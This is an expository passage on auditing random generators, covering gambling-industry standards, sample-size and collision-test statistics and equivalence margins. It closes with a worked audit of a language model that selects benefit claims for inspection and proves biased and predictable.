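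In July 2026, GLI (2026) published a draft of version 4.0 for public comment. The draft keeps both requirements and adds rules for "provably fair" games. In these games, the casino publishes the hash of a secret seed before the bet. The player supplies a second seed, and a published algorithm combines the two to produce the outcome. If the same secret seed serves several games, the algorithm also uses a counter. The casino later reveals its seed so anyone can check it against the hash and recompute the result.

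This proves that the casino didn't change its seed after the bet, but not that it chose the seed fairly beforehand. A casino that knew the player's seed before publishing the hash could try secret seeds until one made the player lose. GLI's draft rules for these generators don't set an order for the two seeds.

GLI has also changed its position on testing during play. In 2020 it required continuous statistical tests on hardware generators. In the draft it advises against them unless the supplier specifies them, arguing that no pass mark catches real faults without raising too many false alarms. This objection is fair when p-values are recomputed daily. A betting test avoids the problem by limiting false alarms over the generator's whole life, but if the bettor has lost money on years of good output, the test will be slow to detect a new fault.

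General standards for testing AI do not appear to make the same double demand. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (November 2025) takes a risk-based approach: testers identify what could go wrong and choose tests to match. The headings in ISO/IEC's final draft cover data quality, model testing and test coverage measures, and none mentions randomness or the predictability of outputs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (draft, December 2025) covers statistical methods, but for assessing robustness. An auditor who follows the risk-based approach can still list predictability as a risk.

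The gambling rules may be the first to apply to AI. A language model that chose slot machine results would presumably have to meet GLI's requirements for generators, and its biased draws would fail them. GLI's summary of the draft (2026) also lists internal controls on the "use of algorithmic processing technologies", a phrase broad enough to include language models.

### How many outputs a test needs

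Suppose a patrol should inspect server A in 25% of rounds, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 30%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of outputs is

n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

With p₀ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.30, the auditor needs about 610 outputs. Detecting a rise to 27.5% takes about 2,400. If the 25% is only an estimate from a reference sample, the auditor needs about 1,250 outputs from each source to detect a rise to 30%.

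For mechanical devices such as wheels, GLI normally asks for at least 10,000 outcomes, which can be too few to reveal a bias that players could exploit. A roulette wheel with 37 pockets pays 35 to 1, so betting on a pocket becomes profitable once its probability exceeds 1/36. Suppose wear has raised one pocket's probability from 2.70% to 2.92%. A player who always bets on it gains an average of 5% of the stake per spin. In 10,000 spins the pocket comes up about 292 times instead of 270, an excess of only 1.3 standard deviations, so a test would usually miss it.

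When there are very many possible outcomes, it is more efficient to count repeats than to count each outcome. If k outcomes are equally likely, two outputs match with probability 1/k. Any other distribution makes matches more common. If its total variation distance from uniform is ε, the probability of a match is at least

(1 + 4ε²) / k.

A sample of n outputs contains about n²/2 pairs, so under the uniform distribution it has about n²/(2k) matches, with a random error of about the square root of that number. The extra matches stand out only when they exceed this error, which requires n to be of the order of

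√k / ε².

In 2008 the statistician Liam Paninski proved that no test can do fundamentally better. For the 17 million bingo combinations, this method needs about 370,000 draws to detect a distance of 0.1, while a chi-square test with five expected draws per combination would need 86 million.

For passwords, even the square root of the number of possibilities is too many to generate. A set of 70 characters allows 70¹⁶, or about 3.3 × 10²⁹, passwords of 16 characters, and the square root of that is 5.8 × 10¹⁴. A program that produced a million passwords a second would take 18 years to generate that many.

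Refuting a bad generator can take far fewer outputs. In a sample of 50 uniform passwords, the chance of even one repeat is less than 1 in 10²⁶, so the repeats from Claude Opus 4.6 were enough to show that its passwords were not uniform. But a sample without repeats proves little. Suppose a program picks evenly from a fixed list of a trillion passwords. An auditor who collects 10,000 of them has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing a repeat. Yet a thief with the list and a stolen MD5 hash could test every entry in about five seconds on the graphics card that Kaspersky used.

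Sampling can therefore show that such a generator is flawed but not that it is sound, so auditors inspect its design. Saarinen's points for a design review include whether the generator starts with enough entropy, whether new seed material can enter it safely, and whether the design leaves room for a backdoor. Output samples reveal almost nothing about these points, and testing them can miss simpler faults too. Saarinen notes that one generator in NIST's manual repeats certain bytes at intervals of 1,024 bytes, and that NIST's tests do not detect it. If the randomness comes from physical noise, the auditor can also use the min-entropy estimates in SP 800-90B.

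### Deviations too small to matter

When outputs are easy to generate, the auditor has the opposite problem, because a test on a large enough sample will reject a generator for even the slightest flaw. With ten billion draws, a chi-square test would almost certainly reject the card program that uses remainders, although its favoured cards come up only 0.05% more often than the others.

To avoid this, the auditor decides before the audit on the smallest deviation that would matter, called the *equivalence margin*. The null hypothesis is then that the deviation is at least as large as the margin, and the generator passes only if the test rejects it. The auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the deviation and checks that all of it lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one at each end of the margin.

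Suppose the target is 25%, with a margin of one percentage point either way. If the share in a million outputs is 25.2%, an ordinary test rejects exact fidelity with a p-value of about 0.000004, but the generator passes because the interval, 25.13% to 25.27%, is within the margin. If the share in 100 outputs is 28%, the p-value is 0.49 and an ordinary test doesn't reject exact fidelity. But the interval runs from 21% to 35%, so the auditor can't pass this generator without more data. Even a perfect generator needs about 16,000 outputs for an 80% chance of passing with this margin, or 4,000 with a margin of two points.

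The margin should reflect how much harm a deviation does. In the patrol that Gu and colleagues tested, uniform inspection limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. An operator who would accept 76% needs every server to get at least 24% of the inspections. The auditor can report the attacker's success rate beside the p-value, so that readers learn both how strong the evidence of a deviation is and how much harm the deviation does.

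When there is no opponent, the auditor can measure the distance between the observed and intended distributions instead of a payoff. The auditor should compare this distance with what chance alone produces. For example, the observed frequencies in 1,000 rolls of a perfect ten-sided die have an average total variation distance of about 0.04 from uniform.

Gambling operators already use tolerances. The Gambling Commission requires them to compare the share of stakes each game returns to players with the advertised share, and it accepts a daily check on the last 30 days of play. The tolerance has to be wider for more volatile games. Suppose two games both return 95% on average, but the winnings from a £1 bet have a standard deviation of £1 in the first and £10 in the second. After a million bets, the return will typically be off by 0.1 percentage points in the first and by a whole point in the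 second.

An auditor may need both a tolerance of this kind, which allows for chance variation, and an equivalence margin, which allows for real differences too small to matter. The Commission also warns operators against pooling too much play, because pooled results can hide an error that exists only in the mobile version of a game.

### A worked audit

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to choose which claims to inspect. The model handles each claim in a separate call, where it reads the claim and its own last ten decisions, then answers "inspect" or "pay". The office tells claimants the decision immediately. It wants every claim to have a 10% chance of inspection, regardless of who files it or what happened to earlier claims.

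People who file false claims gain by predicting the decisions. Say that a false claim brings £1,000 if the office pays it and costs £12,000 in penalties if the office inspects it. At a 10% risk of inspection, the cheat loses £300 on average:

0.9 × £1,000 − 0.1 × £12,000 = −£300.

Cheating breaks even when the risk is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. The office therefore needs to know that nobody can pick out claims with a risk below about 8%.

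The auditor obtains a log of 25,000 decisions from before the audit, so the office had no chance to treat them specially, and compares some entries with the letters that claimants received. Before analysing the log, the auditor fixes the decision rule. The system passes only if it meets all of these conditions, with each statistical one tested at the 5% level:

- The overall inspection rate is between 9% and 11%.
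- The rates for first-time and other applicants differ by less than two percentage points.
- The rate immediately after an inspection is above 8%.
- The rate is above 8% in the tenth of claims that a trained predictor ranks as safest for a cheat.
- The source code gives no claim a different chance from any other, and nobody can feasibly predict its random numbers.

The system has to meet every condition, so adding checks doesn't make it easier for a bad system to pass, but it does make it harder for a good one. With 25,000 decisions, a perfect system would pass the statistical checks only a little more than three times in four. The predictor check is the main obstacle, because half of the log is used to train the predictor and the check covers only a tenth of the rest. With a test set of about 22,000 claims, a perfect system would pass that check 95% of the time.

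**Marginal test.** The model inspected 2,560 claims, or 10.24%. Against a target of exactly 10%, χ² is 1.6 and p is 0.21. The 90% interval for the overall rate runs from 9.9% to 10.6%, inside the margin. But the model inspected 750 of the 5,000 first-time applicants (15%) and 1,810 of the other 20,000 (9.05%). The interval for the difference runs from 5.1 to 6.8 points, so the model fails the second condition.

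**Sequence test.** Independent decisions with these totals would form about 4,597 runs. The log has 5,018, an excess of more than 14 standard deviations, so the model switches between answers too often. This happens because it almost never inspects two claims in a row. Only 51 of its 2,560 inspections (2%) were followed by another. Two accomplices could exploit this by filing one after the other. The first files an honest claim, and if the office decides to inspect it, the second immediately files a false one.

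**Trained predictor.** The auditor trains a classifier on the first 12,500 decisions, using only facts that a claimant could know, and tests it on the other 12,500. Accuracy is a poor measure because always guessing "pay" is right about 90% of the time. The auditor instead ranks the test claims by predicted risk of inspection and takes the lowest tenth. The audited model inspected 24 of these 1,250 claims, or 1.9%, where a faithful system would have inspected about 125. A cheat who files only in such conditions gains about £750 per claim on average instead of losing £300.

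A check of the source code shows where both faults came from. The prompt contains the full text of the claim, so the model can respond to who is applying. It also contains the last ten decisions and an instruction to inspect one claim in ten, which the model follows by avoiding a second inspection soon after the first. The decision uses no outside random number.

The auditor rejects the system and recommends that a program make the selection. For each claim, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 from the operating system's secure generator and orders an inspection if the number is below 0.1. To check the new code, the reviewer feeds it fixed numbers on either side of 0.1 and confirms that the code never reads the claim. The reviewer must also confirm that staff can't repeat a draw until it picks or spares a particular person.

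The casinos' method guards against that better. Each morning the office publishes the hash of a secret seed, and the program computes every decision from the seed and the claim's number. After the day's decisions are final, the office reveals the seed so the auditor can recompute every decision. The office must assign claim numbers in order of arrival, and only after publishing the hash, or it could choose a seed to suit particular claims. It also has to keep the seed secret during the day, since anyone who saw it could predict every inspection.
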